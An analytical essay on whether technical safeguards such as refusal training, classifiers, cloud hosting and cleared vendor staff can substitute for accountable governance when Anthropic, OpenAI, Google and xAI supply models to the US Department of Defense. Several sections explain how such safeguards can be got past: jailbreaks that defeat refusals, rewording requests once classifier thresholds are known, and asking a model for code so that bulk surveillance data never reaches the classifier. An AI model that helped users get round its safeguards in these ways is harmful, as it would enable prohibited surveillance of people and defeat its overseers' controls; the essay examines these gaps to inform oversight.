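# Can technical safeguards replace accountable governance when AI is supplied to national security customers?

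## What is the disagreement, and where did it come from?

Companies that build large AI models sell them to armed forces and intelligence agencies as well as to businesses and the public. In the United States, the disagreement centres on four sellers, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and one buyer, the Department of Defense. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that staff at the department and other security agencies have used the company's Claude models for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. A "national security customer" is any military, intelligence or related government body that buys or uses a model for defence or security work, either directly from the developer or through a contractor.

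A model that can find patterns in foreign intercepts can also find them in the location and purchase records of a country's own residents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have therefore announced red lines, meaning uses they say they will not allow. Two that recur are mass domestic surveillance and weapons that choose and attack targets without proper human control. The disagreement is about what would ensure that customers respect these limits when the work is secret and almost nobody outside the customer's buildings can observe it.

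The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, also known as the Pentagon, the Department of War. President Trump's Executive Order 14347, *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025) in the Federal Register, permits the new name as a secondary title but keeps "Department of Defense" wherever a statute uses it. Associated Press' *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted in July 2026 to make the change law. Congress had still not finished the defence bill containing it in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

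Sellers often answer the worry about red lines by pointing to technical safeguards, which are measures built into a model or the system around it to prevent, detect or record prohibited uses. Training can make a model decline a request, which is called a refusal. A classifier, a smaller model that scores prompts or outputs, can flag or block those it classifies as prohibited. OpenAI calls its set of these measures a safety stack. A usage policy, by contrast, is a written statement of what a customer may not do, and it may have no technical enforcement.

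The critics' alternative is accountable governance, under which named people must answer for the use of a system. It has three parts. First, somebody must have the power to impose consequences that the rules set out in advance, as a health inspector can close a restaurant with a filthy kitchen. Second, there must be an independent audit, in which a body that neither the vendor nor the using unit controls examines the system and its records. Investors in a listed company rely on an outside accounting firm because the managers keep the books. Third, there must be an escalation path, a set procedure for who must hear of a suspected violation, by when, and who may pause the use. After an aircraft accident in the United States, for example, the operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately, and the Federal Aviation Administration can ground other aircraft of the same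 type.

### The two positions

Supporters of technical safeguards argue that a classifier can block a request before the model answers, whereas a contract clause at best gives the vendor a claim afterwards, and only if the vendor finds out. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI said other developers had reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. It said it would instead supply its models only through the cloud, run the safety stack itself and keep security-cleared staff involved, which would let it check for itself whether the customer had crossed a red line. Supporters add that engineers can make such measures verifiable even on classified systems, so that nobody has to take the vendor's word for them.

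Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, grants that technical enforcement may be able to stop misuse as it happens, which contract terms cannot do. But she objects in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) that nobody has settled who prevails when a safeguard blocks something the government considers lawful. The government is the first to interpret what the law allows, and often the only one to do so at the time. It has also shown that it will punish a supplier that disagrees.

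Competition further weakens the vendor's bargaining position. Tillipman quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling employees he hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". Altman expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. If Altman is right, the government is only tolerating the safeguards and could switch to a more compliant vendor.

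A second criticism concerns who does the checking. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argued in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that the public needs independent assessment. Khlaaf was talking about the risk forecasts that the companies agreed to give the Pentagon, but the objection also applies to a vendor's assurance that its classifiers work.

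Neither camp argues for safeguards alone or rules alone. OpenAI lists contract terms and existing law alongside its safety stack, and it now supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In an October 2026 letter to California's governor, it also backed a requirement for annual independent audits, though a state rule would probably not apply to a classified federal network. The remaining dispute is about how much protection a safeguard provides when the rules around it are missing or secret, or when the customer can change them.

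Pentagon leaders hold a third position, that the law already limits what the military may do and that suppliers should not add limits of their own. Amodei, whose company has fought the Pentagon hardest, agrees with part of this. He wrote that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

### How a model reaches the customer

What a safeguard can do depends heavily on how the model reaches the customer. Supply routes differ in who holds the contract with the government and, independently, in where the model runs.

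In a direct contract, the developer signs with the Department and can negotiate its own terms. Tillipman notes that much of the reporting suggests the recent deals are Other Transaction agreements, and Anthropic's 2025 deal certainly was one. These are US government agreements outside the standard federal procurement rules, and their remedies are largely whatever the parties negotiate.

The other contractual route is through an integrator, a company that builds a larger system and places the developer's model inside it. Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, is the main example. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Google, OpenAI to Lead Development of AI Agents for Department of Defense* quotes a July 2025 statement in which Anthropic said Claude was part of working systems on classified networks through partners like Palantir. One such system is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Tillipman, citing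 the Washington Post, writes that Claude was generating proposed targets in that system during the 2026 campaign in Iran. When a model is supplied through an integrator, the developer's agreement may be with the integrator, and its terms may differ from those of any deal the developer has with the government.

As to where the model runs, there are three broad possibilities:

- In a vendor-run cloud, the customer's requests travel to servers where the developer, or a cloud company working with it, operates the model. The developer can update its classifiers and may be able to see how people use the system.
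- An air-gapped network has no physical connection to outside networks, so the vendor cannot reach it remotely. Somebody has to bring in the model, its safeguards and every later update.
- Edge deployment puts the model on a local device such as a drone or a vehicle. OpenAI says it does not supply models this way to the Department, because a fully autonomous weapon would need one on board.

These categories overlap in practice. A cloud can run inside a classified network, so knowing that a system is in a cloud is not enough to tell whether the developer's staff can access the servers.

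Commercial models also reach the Pentagon through several channels, and a developer's promise about one may not hold for the others. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), said it was giving staff access through an Army workspace run on Ask Sage's software, the Department's Advana analytics platform, Maven, and the nodes of a system called Edge Data Mesh. The Department has since built its own portal, GenAI.mil. More than 1.3 million of its personnel used the portal within five months, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, a release of May 1, 2026. The Department later added a government version of xAI's model, Grok.

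### From prototypes to a break

On July 14, 2025, the CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out multi-step tasks. The Pentagon did not say which missions the work would serve (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The Intercept sued for the paperwork and obtained over 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The documents showed that the companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", to refine their models for areas that included intelligence analysis and autonomous systems, and to brief the Pentagon on the risks of future models. The prototypes later became the basis of tools on classified networks.

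On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), that changed the terms on which the Department buys AI. He ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. This language, which also appears as "all lawful purposes" and "all lawful uses", lets the government use a model for any purpose the law permits, without further limits from the vendor. Hegseth also wrote that the Department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads those words as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms, since a model that refuses a lawful request is constrained whatever its contract says. The memo does not mention classifiers or refusals, but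 her reading fits its overall aim.

Hegseth told the Department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as its makers and users intend. He wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers", and set up a monthly board that could waive requirements not imposed by statute. He did ask for an accountable leader for each of seven flagship projects, but their monthly reports were to cover progress, with a focus on the pace of deployment.

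Anthropic's existing position conflicted with this policy. Amodei wrote that two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, had never been part of the company's contracts with the Department and should not be added. He argued that surveillance law had fallen behind because agencies may buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of any person's life. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that current models are not reliable enough. Amodei had been negotiating for weeks with Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*. By Amodei's account, the Department threatened to drop the company, label it a supply chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards.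 On February 26, he publicly refused to remove them.

The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced a supply chain risk designation, a legal finding that excludes a supplier from certain government systems on security grounds. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work, which allowed use for "all lawful purposes". On March 2, after a public backlash, OpenAI published additional language on domestic surveillance.

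The two companies' red lines were nearly identical, though OpenAI had a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. The companies differed over how to uphold them. Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself. OpenAI accepted contract limits that refer to existing law and Pentagon policy, and based much of its public case on the safety stack. OpenAI's choice is why the argument over technical safeguards became so intense in the spring of 2026.

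Google followed on Monday, April 27, by amending its existing contract, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Its terms were reportedly looser than OpenAI's. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), citing The Information, reported that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own. Google said it remained committed to the principle that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly objected that his employer "can't veto usage". By May 1 the Department of War had agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google,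 Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX.

Anthropic was not among them. It had sued in March. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that a California judge struck down one designation in August and an appeals court upheld another in September. By then the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). On October 13, the company asked for a rehearing. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* describes the wider supply deal it announced two weeks later with the government's civilian purchasing agency.

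### Three questions that people run together

Much of the public argument has confused three questions about safeguards such as a classifier meant to block requests to track people inside the United States: whether the safeguard works, whether outsiders can know that it works, and who is accountable when it fails.

Whether the classifier works is an engineering question. It has to catch such requests in the words analysts use and still allow lawful foreign intelligence work. Testers with the right access could measure both.

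Outsiders need access and evidence to know how the AI is used, and even a perfect classifier would not give them that. OpenAI wrote that its set-up would let it "independently verify" its red lines, meaning independently of the Pentagon. An independent audit would also have to be independent of OpenAI. OpenAI's February 27 amendment, among the contract papers The Intercept obtained, has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, which proves little because the government had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks. Sometimes the vendor does not know how its AI was used either. Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether his company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that, by The Intercept's account, killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

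Suppose the classifier misses a request and an analyst builds the prohibited profile. A better classifier would make this rarer, but it would not determine who has to be told, who may suspend the analyst's access, or whether anyone loses a job or a contract over it. OpenAI's published answer is that it could terminate the agreement but does not expect to need to. Accountability without safeguards would also leave a gap. Even if a general were personally answerable for every use of a model with no safeguards, the first person an analyst tracked unlawfully would be no better protected at the time.

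## What are the technical safeguards, and what does each one do?

OpenAI's statement of February 28, 2026 is the fullest account any vendor has given of the safeguards around a model on a classified military network. OpenAI set three red lines, under which the Department may not use its models to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, to direct autonomous weapons, or to automate high-stakes decisions, such as those in a "social credit" scheme. OpenAI relies on four safeguards to enforce these limits: a model trained to refuse, classifiers that the company runs and updates, cloud hosting, and OpenAI staff with security clearances. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, argued in a post that technical controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses anyway" (quoted in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, Glover, 2026). Citing these safeguards,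 the contract and existing law, OpenAI said of both mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons that it was "confident that this cannot happen".

Many of these safeguards were still planned in spring 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in early March that OpenAI had yet to build some of the technical systems it was counting on. In a May 12 letter to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) said it "will incorporate" guardrails to "refuse, limit, or redirect" requests that would help prohibited activity. By September, a spokesman was telling The Intercept that the company's tools refuse uses that cross the red lines. OpenAI has not published when any particular layer went into service.

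A single request can show how the layers would work. An analyst at a regional military command has a file the command bought from a data broker. Each of its forty million rows gives a phone's advertising ID, a latitude, a longitude and a time. The analyst uploads the file and asks for a summary of how many phones there are, what area they cover, and where their owners tend to spend the night.

The case is invented, but the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought bulk smartphone location data and did not believe it needed a warrant, according to Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. OpenAI's agreement excludes the Department's intelligence agencies, but they may not be the only buyers. Senator Ron Wyden said in 2020 that one broker's lawyers had confirmed that it sold data to US military customers through defence contractors. Mulligan conceded that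 OpenAI cannot protect against an agency buying such data, so its safeguards can work only once somebody gives the data to the model.

The analyst could type the same words whether the phones belong to sailors in a foreign port or to people in Ohio whom the command means to follow. The first request is ordinary intelligence work, but the second falls under the ban that OpenAI added on March 2, which covers personal data bought on the market.

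### Training and refusals

A language model learns to refuse requests in the later stages of its training. The developer either gives it example requests with preferred answers or has people and other models score its answers. The developer then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the preferred or high-scoring answers more likely. This gives the model only a tendency to refuse. Nobody can look up in the weights whether it will refuse a particular request, so testers have to make the request many times, in many wordings, and count the refusals.

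The model receives the analyst's typed request, the earlier conversation, any standing instructions from whoever set up the system, and some or all of the file. It does not receive the analyst's orders, the broker's invoice or the command's plans for the summary. If the model refuses, it prevents the use with no human involved at the time. The people who shaped that refusal did so months earlier, when they selected the training examples.

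Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI but was giving his own views, illustrates the weakness of this layer in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) with an imagined tax agency staffed by AI. An AI agent told to audit someone may have no way to know that officials chose that person for political reasons, whereas a human auditor might learn this from the news. The model handling the location file would also lack context, so it would probably write the summary. Even when a model has learned to refuse, users can sometimes get round its training with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to defeat it. Transformer cites researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute who reported finding universal jailbreaks for every system they tested.

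It is also unclear how readily the military's version refuses requests. OpenAI wrote that it does not supply the Department with "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. A model could fit that description and still refuse much less than the public one. Military work would require it to refuse somewhat less, because the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help prioritise targets for drone strikes.

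A contract document in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes "OpenAI Mission Models", built for national security, with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed that wording and the company rejected it, and the Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. Their account may be right, but a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. The February 27 agreement has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out its text.

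According to *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026), Altman told employees that if the model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply. That assurance offers less protection if OpenAI has already trained out most of the model's refusals.

### Classifiers

A classifier runs alongside the main model. Its developers train it on texts that people have labelled as prohibited or permitted, and it gives each new text a score, for instance between 0 and 1. Engineers choose the threshold score that separates prohibited text from permitted text. They can use one classifier to score the prompt before it reaches the model and another to score the answer, and the second can cut the answer off partway through.

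They must also choose what happens above the threshold. The software can block the exchange, which prevents the use without human action. Or it can let the exchange through and send an alert, which only detects the use and has no effect until a person acts on it. Anthropic's model for classified networks had classifiers that could do either, according to the blogger thezvi in *A Tale of Three Contracts*. OpenAI has not said which of its classifiers block and which only flag.

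Suppose the analyst's request scores 0.3. It passes if the threshold is 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would flag the request, but might flag many harmless requests about shipping or weather that also contain coordinates and times.

Before a classifier can be trained to detect prohibited requests about location data, someone has to decide which requests are prohibited. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army whom thezvi quotes, played an "evil" Pentagon lawyer to show how hard that is. His example was the question "Who in Tulsa had a Samsung phone around 41st Street on March 2nd?" He wrote that such a lawyer could argue that a single search of purchased data is not surveillance, tracking or monitoring. A court might never rule on that argument, but the people labelling the classifier's training data have to decide whether to accept it.

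Barak accepts that no safety stack can be perfect, but argues that it does not need to be, because mass surveillance gives the safeguards many chances to catch it. The arithmetic supports him if the surveillance takes many separate requests. A classifier that flags only 1 in 100 prohibited requests, with an independent chance each time, has about a 99 per cent chance of flagging at least one of 500 (1 − 0.99^500).

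But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a wording that gets past the classifier once will probably get past it again. Bulk analysis also doesn't need many requests. The analyst could ask the model once for a short program that sorts phones by where they are overnight, then run it over all forty million rows on the government's own computers. The classifier would receive a few dozen lines of ordinary-looking code and none of the data.

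### Cloud hosting

Hosting keeps the other safeguards in place but does not itself block requests. Because the weights stay on the vendor's servers, a user cannot retrain the model to remove its refusals or switch off the classifier. The vendor can also install a better classifier, replace the model or suspend an account, although on a classified network it may need the government's cooperation.

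The servers can also log who sent what, and when. If the analyst splits the job into fifty small questions, each innocent on its own, only a reviewer or program with access to that log could connect them. A log's usefulness depends on who may search it and how long it is kept, because by itself it doesn't prevent or detect anything. Business customers often negotiate for a vendor to keep no prompts at all. OpenAI has not published what it keeps from classified work.

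The analyst could also avoid OpenAI's cloud. Seven other companies had agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks by May. Commercial location data is often unclassified, so the command might not need a classified network. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom ChatGPT for the Pentagon's own portal almost three weeks before the classified deal. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved it for unclassified work at the end of August, after months of security testing. OpenAI's February 28 statement describes the safeguards for classified systems, and its promises about classifiers and cleared staff do not automatically apply to the portal.

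### Cleared staff

OpenAI promised that "forward-deployed" engineers with security clearances would work alongside the customer, and that safety and alignment researchers, also with clearances, would be "in the loop". In weapons policy, a system with a human in the loop usually needs that person's approval before it acts. OpenAI has not said that its staff approve anything, and they could not read every request on a busy network, so "in the loop" presumably means that they can look at some of what happens and advise on it.

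Under the February 27 agreement, the engineers help government employees set up and use the system. The engineers may work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run military operations. In its May letter, OpenAI gave these embedded engineers a second job, to "provide oversight" and help identify emerging risks. The two jobs conflict, because an engineer who reports a command for misuse has to go on working with it. The government also grants the engineers' clearances and can withdraw them.

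An engineer would learn of the location file if the analyst asked for help with it, if a classifier sent an alert to someone on the team, or if the engineer had access to the logs and happened to look. There is no public information on what the engineer could do next. OpenAI told Amnesty that it will work with the Department to remediate any "noncompliant activity" it identifies, so the Department would help correct its own violations.

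Clearance requirements also limit the researchers' work. Barak calls building safety for unfamiliar applications under these conditions a "challenging enterprise" and says Altman promised to start with the least risky and most familiar uses. People without clearances cannot study the traffic where the classifiers fail, so a small group has to find and fix the gaps.

### The cloud and autonomous weapons

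OpenAI's most definite claim for its architecture is that cloud-only hosting rules out fully autonomous weapons. Barak argues that the main selling point of an autonomous drone is that it can keep working when an enemy jams its radio link, which a drone that depends on a distant data centre cannot do. Barak adds that a large general-purpose model is very poorly suited to steering a weapon. Recent practice seems to support this reasoning. The Intercept cites a New York Times report from August on fully autonomous drones whose machine-learning software runs on Nvidia chips.

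As long as OpenAI keeps control of the weights, cloud-only hosting prevents anyone from loading its model onto a drone and sending the drone out of radio contact. But this was already the least likely misuse. Barak himself doubts that running a killer drone from a cloud model was "ever a real possibility".

The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon does not depend on where the computing happens. Its Directive 3000.09 applies the term to a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon with a working data link could meet that definition while a model hundreds of miles away chose the targets. Air defence guns around a fixed base, for example, could use a cable that no enemy can jam. Choosing a target may also take seconds or minutes, which is enough time for a large model, even if steering towards the target requires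 a faster response.

In a more realistic case, the model is several steps away from the weapon. It reads drone footage and intercepted messages in the cloud and returns a ranked list of targets, which another company's software passes on. Whether the result is an autonomous weapon depends on what happens to the list. An officer may study each entry for an hour or click "approve" every few seconds, or the software may send the coordinates directly to a launcher. OpenAI's servers would do the same work in each case. Glover relays an unnamed source's remark to The Verge that large algorithms in the cloud already carry out much of the "kill chain", the sequence from identifying a target to attacking it. According to thezvi, Anthropic believed the cloud restriction made no difference because the models would run in the cloud anyway.

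Claude has reportedly already helped humans select targets in Iran. Barak expects that OpenAI's models may eventually do the same, and says the company must not expand into that use without very extensive testing. Hosting a model in the cloud also would not prevent it from writing the targeting code for a drone, or from labeling the images that train a smaller model to fly one.

Restricting deployment to the cloud offers almost no protection against mass surveillance because, according to The Verge's source, such surveillance involves so much data that it is practically impossible to run anywhere else.

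### What OpenAI could verify

OpenAI has promised to "independently verify" its red lines, partly by running and updating its own classifiers. This checking is independent only of the customer, because OpenAI sells the model, built the classifier and would face an expensive dispute with the Pentagon if it found a violation. Even an honest vendor would have trouble verifying compliance, because many of the facts that determine whether a use crosses a red line never reach its servers.

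| Red line | What the servers could record | What OpenAI would have to learn from the Department |
|---|---|---|
| Mass domestic surveillance | Requests about people, places or datasets | Whether the people are in the United States, and why the analyst wants the result |
| Directing autonomous weapons | Requests to identify or rank targets | Whether a person decided on the attack, or software passed the answer to a weapon |
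| High-stakes automated decisions | Requests to assess a particular person | Whether an official examined the assessment before acting on it |

Cleared engineers might learn some of the missing facts from the people they work with, depending on what those people choose to mention and which rooms the engineers can enter.

If a classifier raises no alerts for six months, either nobody has tried anything prohibited or it has missed every attempt. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by sending known prohibited requests through the live system and counting how many it misses. Its cleared staff could also read a random sample of the traffic that raised no alerts. The company has not said whether it does either. Without such tests, the architecture helps OpenAI look for violations but does not let it establish that there have been none.

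OpenAI has since described its role more modestly, writing in August that it "does not perform an oversight role over the government, nor should it". This is compatible with its earlier position if verifying means only that OpenAI watches for breaches of its own terms. But those terms refer repeatedly to what the law allows, and OpenAI now says that public authorities must judge whether the government's conduct is lawful.

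### The July 2026 principles

On July 8 OpenAI published principles for all its national security and law enforcement work, including the existing agreement with the Department. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says the company held listening sessions for staff and took outside advice from David Kris, a national security expert, when writing them. It also restates the three February red lines as contractual restrictions and describes them as consistent with the new principles.

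The principles are more permissive about weapons than the February wording suggests. OpenAI says it will not support systems that "autonomously identify, select, and engage targets" without appropriate human authorisation and limits set by humans. But it says appropriate human judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", as long as people make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other constraints. A system that picked and attacked individual vehicles within such limits could satisfy the principles and still be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. The February restriction, as written, would forbid OpenAI's technology from directing that system. The engineers who write the classifier's labels need to know whether to follow the principles or the February restriction.

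Targeting is "not categorically disallowed" either. Systems that automate substantial parts of it get "heightened scrutiny", in which OpenAI's reviewers consider how close the system is to the use of force and whether humans can effectively manage it. OpenAI also recognises that the person checking a system's output may defer to it or lack the time to assess it, and promises to consider whether the system allows that person to exercise real judgment. This is a better test than the location of the servers, but OpenAI can apply it only when it reviews a proposed project, before anyone knows how hurried officers will use the tool.

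The principles are more specific about surveillance than the red line is. They rule out unauthorised or unconstrained monitoring of a country's own population, retaliation against people for exercising their rights, and inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people in order to disadvantage them. The analyst's summary might pass. If the analyst then asked which phone owners attend a mosque, the prompt would contain the sensitive trait, which a classifier could detect, but probably not the intention to disadvantage them.

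The technical commitments are looser than in February, when running and updating classifiers was part of the architecture. The July text lists audit logs, "misuse classifiers" and AI-enabled oversight tools as examples of additions to government oversight of high-risk deployments, "where the risk warrants". It neither withdraws nor repeats the earlier promise about the Pentagon. OpenAI also accepts that its own visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive environments, but it adds a condition that the February statement lacked, that it should not deploy powerful systems "where no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee their use".

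OpenAI says it will apply all this in the way common law works, with decisions on particular projects building up precedent. It commits to sharing those precedents within the company, subject to legal and security obligations, but not to publishing them.

On August 18, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) added $5 million in training, technical support and credits for government oversight bodies. Over the following year, OpenAI also plans to pilot tools that let authorised reviewers examine a model's inputs, outputs and use of other software in a government decision. The reviewers' institutions, not OpenAI, would control the evidence and findings. Such tools could help reconstruct what the analyst did with the location file, if someone had kept the records. In late November, Broadband Breakfast was still citing the July principles as the company's limits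 on military use.

### What remains undisclosed

OpenAI has named its safeguards without publishing most of the facts that would show how much they do:

- how often the models supplied for classified work refuse, and how their training differs from that of the public versions
- how the classifiers' developers define a prohibited request, where they set the thresholds, and whether a high score blocks the request or only raises an alert
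- how many prohibited requests the classifiers miss and how many permitted ones they flag, and on what tests
- what the system logs, for how long, and whether anyone can connect a user's separate requests
- who reviews alerts, how quickly, and whether that person works for OpenAI or the Department
- how many cleared engineers and researchers are involved, where they work, and whether any of them can suspend a user

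There are fair reasons to keep some of this secret. A user who knew the thresholds and had a copy of the classifier could reword a request until it passed. Knowing how many reviewers there are and who employs them would help an evader much less. Days after the deal, Barak wrote that companies in this position "can and should at least be public about the process".

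## Who controls the safeguards once a model runs on a classified network?

A safeguard restrains a customer only if the customer cannot switch it off, loosen it or ignore its alerts. On a classified network, the customer decides who enters the building and which software the computers run. A vendor can influence the safeguards only through access to the servers, the contract, or the way it trained the model before delivery.

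The table compares four vendors and marks the type of evidence for each entry. A "court finding" is a fact that a federal judge accepted in Anthropic's lawsuit, and a "contract document" is government paperwork that The Intercept obtained. "Filters" are classifiers and other adjustable safety settings.

| | Anthropic (Claude Gov) | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who hosts the model? | Anthropic's partners or the Pentagon (court finding) | A cloud service, with a safety stack that OpenAI runs (company statement) | Unclear, though the deal covers classified work (press report) | Unclear, though the deal covers classified systems (press report) |
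| Who sees prompts and alerts? | Not Anthropic (court finding) | Cleared OpenAI staff are "in the loop", with unspecified access (company statement); the government blacked out the oversight section (contract document) | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Who can change the filters? | Not Anthropic, unless it supplies a new model, which the Pentagon tests first (court finding) | OpenAI, at its "full discretion" (company statement) | Google, which must help make changes the government requests (press report) | No public evidence |
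| Who can stop the model? | Not Anthropic (court finding) | OpenAI could end the contract after a breach, but has not mentioned a technical shut-off (company statement) | Google has no veto over lawful operations (press report) | Unclear; xAI accepted "all lawful use" (press report) |

The strongest evidence is about Anthropic, which had almost no control over the safeguards. OpenAI claims the most control, but the only public evidence for this is the company's own statements.

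### Claude Gov after delivery

Claude Gov is a set of Claude models Anthropic built for national security users. The Pentagon has used them since March 2025 through Anthropic's partners' platforms. Most of what the public knows about their safeguards came out because the Pentagon accused Anthropic of having too much control. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had negotiated with the company, justified its designation as a supply chain risk in a four-page memo, arguing that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic’s Fight* (Batt, 2026) reports that the government told the court in March that developers keep "privileged access" to deployed models because the models need "constant tuning", and that Anthropic denied this.

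By August, the government had backed away from that claim. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge who struck down the designation treated it as undisputed that Anthropic has no such access. The company hands the model to the Department or to one of its main contractors and does not run it afterwards. It cannot read the Department's prompts or access, alter or shut down the model. It also cannot patch a flaw as a software company would. To change how Claude Gov behaves, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement.

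The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that check for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block an answer or otherwise affect the model. Anthropic cannot read the scores. The blogger thezvi described classifiers on Anthropic's classified model that could block requests as well as flag them, but the judge's findings contradict that account and are better evidence.

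If the analyst with forty million rows of phone locations gave Claude Gov the file to summarize, the monitor might give the request a high score, but it would not stop the analyst from getting the summary. Somebody on the government's side could presumably look up the score later, but the judge did not establish who, or whether anyone reads the scores.

The usage policy was no stronger. Anthropic had written a looser version for the Pentagon's work, which by January 2026 permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The judge called the policy a "purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The two restrictions that Hegseth demanded Anthropic drop in February were therefore contract terms, backed at most by any refusals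 the company had trained into the model. OpenAI's complaint that other developers relied mainly on usage policies was fair in the case of Claude Gov.

A model keeps its trained refusals wherever the customer runs it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model suit the agency's work. In that case the vendor controlled the refusals and used that control to meet the customer's needs.

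The Department controls which models it admits. Before a new Claude model goes into use, the Department and outside cloud companies test its security and evaluate it, using prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its behaviour with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not perform or supervise this evaluation and only responds to feedback and requests. If Anthropic trained a stricter model, analysts would get it only if the Department approved it. The judge did not say whether the evaluators treat additional refusals as a strength or a fault, but Hegseth's January memo strongly suggests that he considers them a fault.

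Most of these technical details come from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Before a May hearing, the company also told an appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch" for deployed models, as Axios' *Anthropic* reported. Anthropic had a strong motive to play down its control, but Ramasamy's account is much more credible than an ordinary company statement. The government knows its own networks and had good reason to produce a counterexample, but it produced none, and its lawyers relied on his description of the testing in their own argument.

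The judge's findings cover Claude Gov on the Pentagon's systems. They do not establish who controls the safeguards on Anthropic's newer Mythos model. The judge cited news reports that the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos in the spring.

### What Anthropic could still influence

Anthropic had no access to the prompts, but it could hear about a use from someone who had seen it. One of its executives questioned the use of Claude in a particular operation while talking to a company that supplies the Department with operational software. The record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the job or whether it should be used for it. There is no sign that Anthropic tried to stop the use, and Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection. Michael's memo still listed the executive's questions among the reasons to consider Anthropic a threat.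 A vendor in this position depends on what its partners choose to mention, and it takes a commercial risk by asking about it.

Michael also accused Anthropic of demanding an "approval role" in the operational decision chain. He later explained that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy. Even if Michael's account is right, the call would have been a contractual duty, and nothing in Claude Gov would have made an officer wait for the company's answer.

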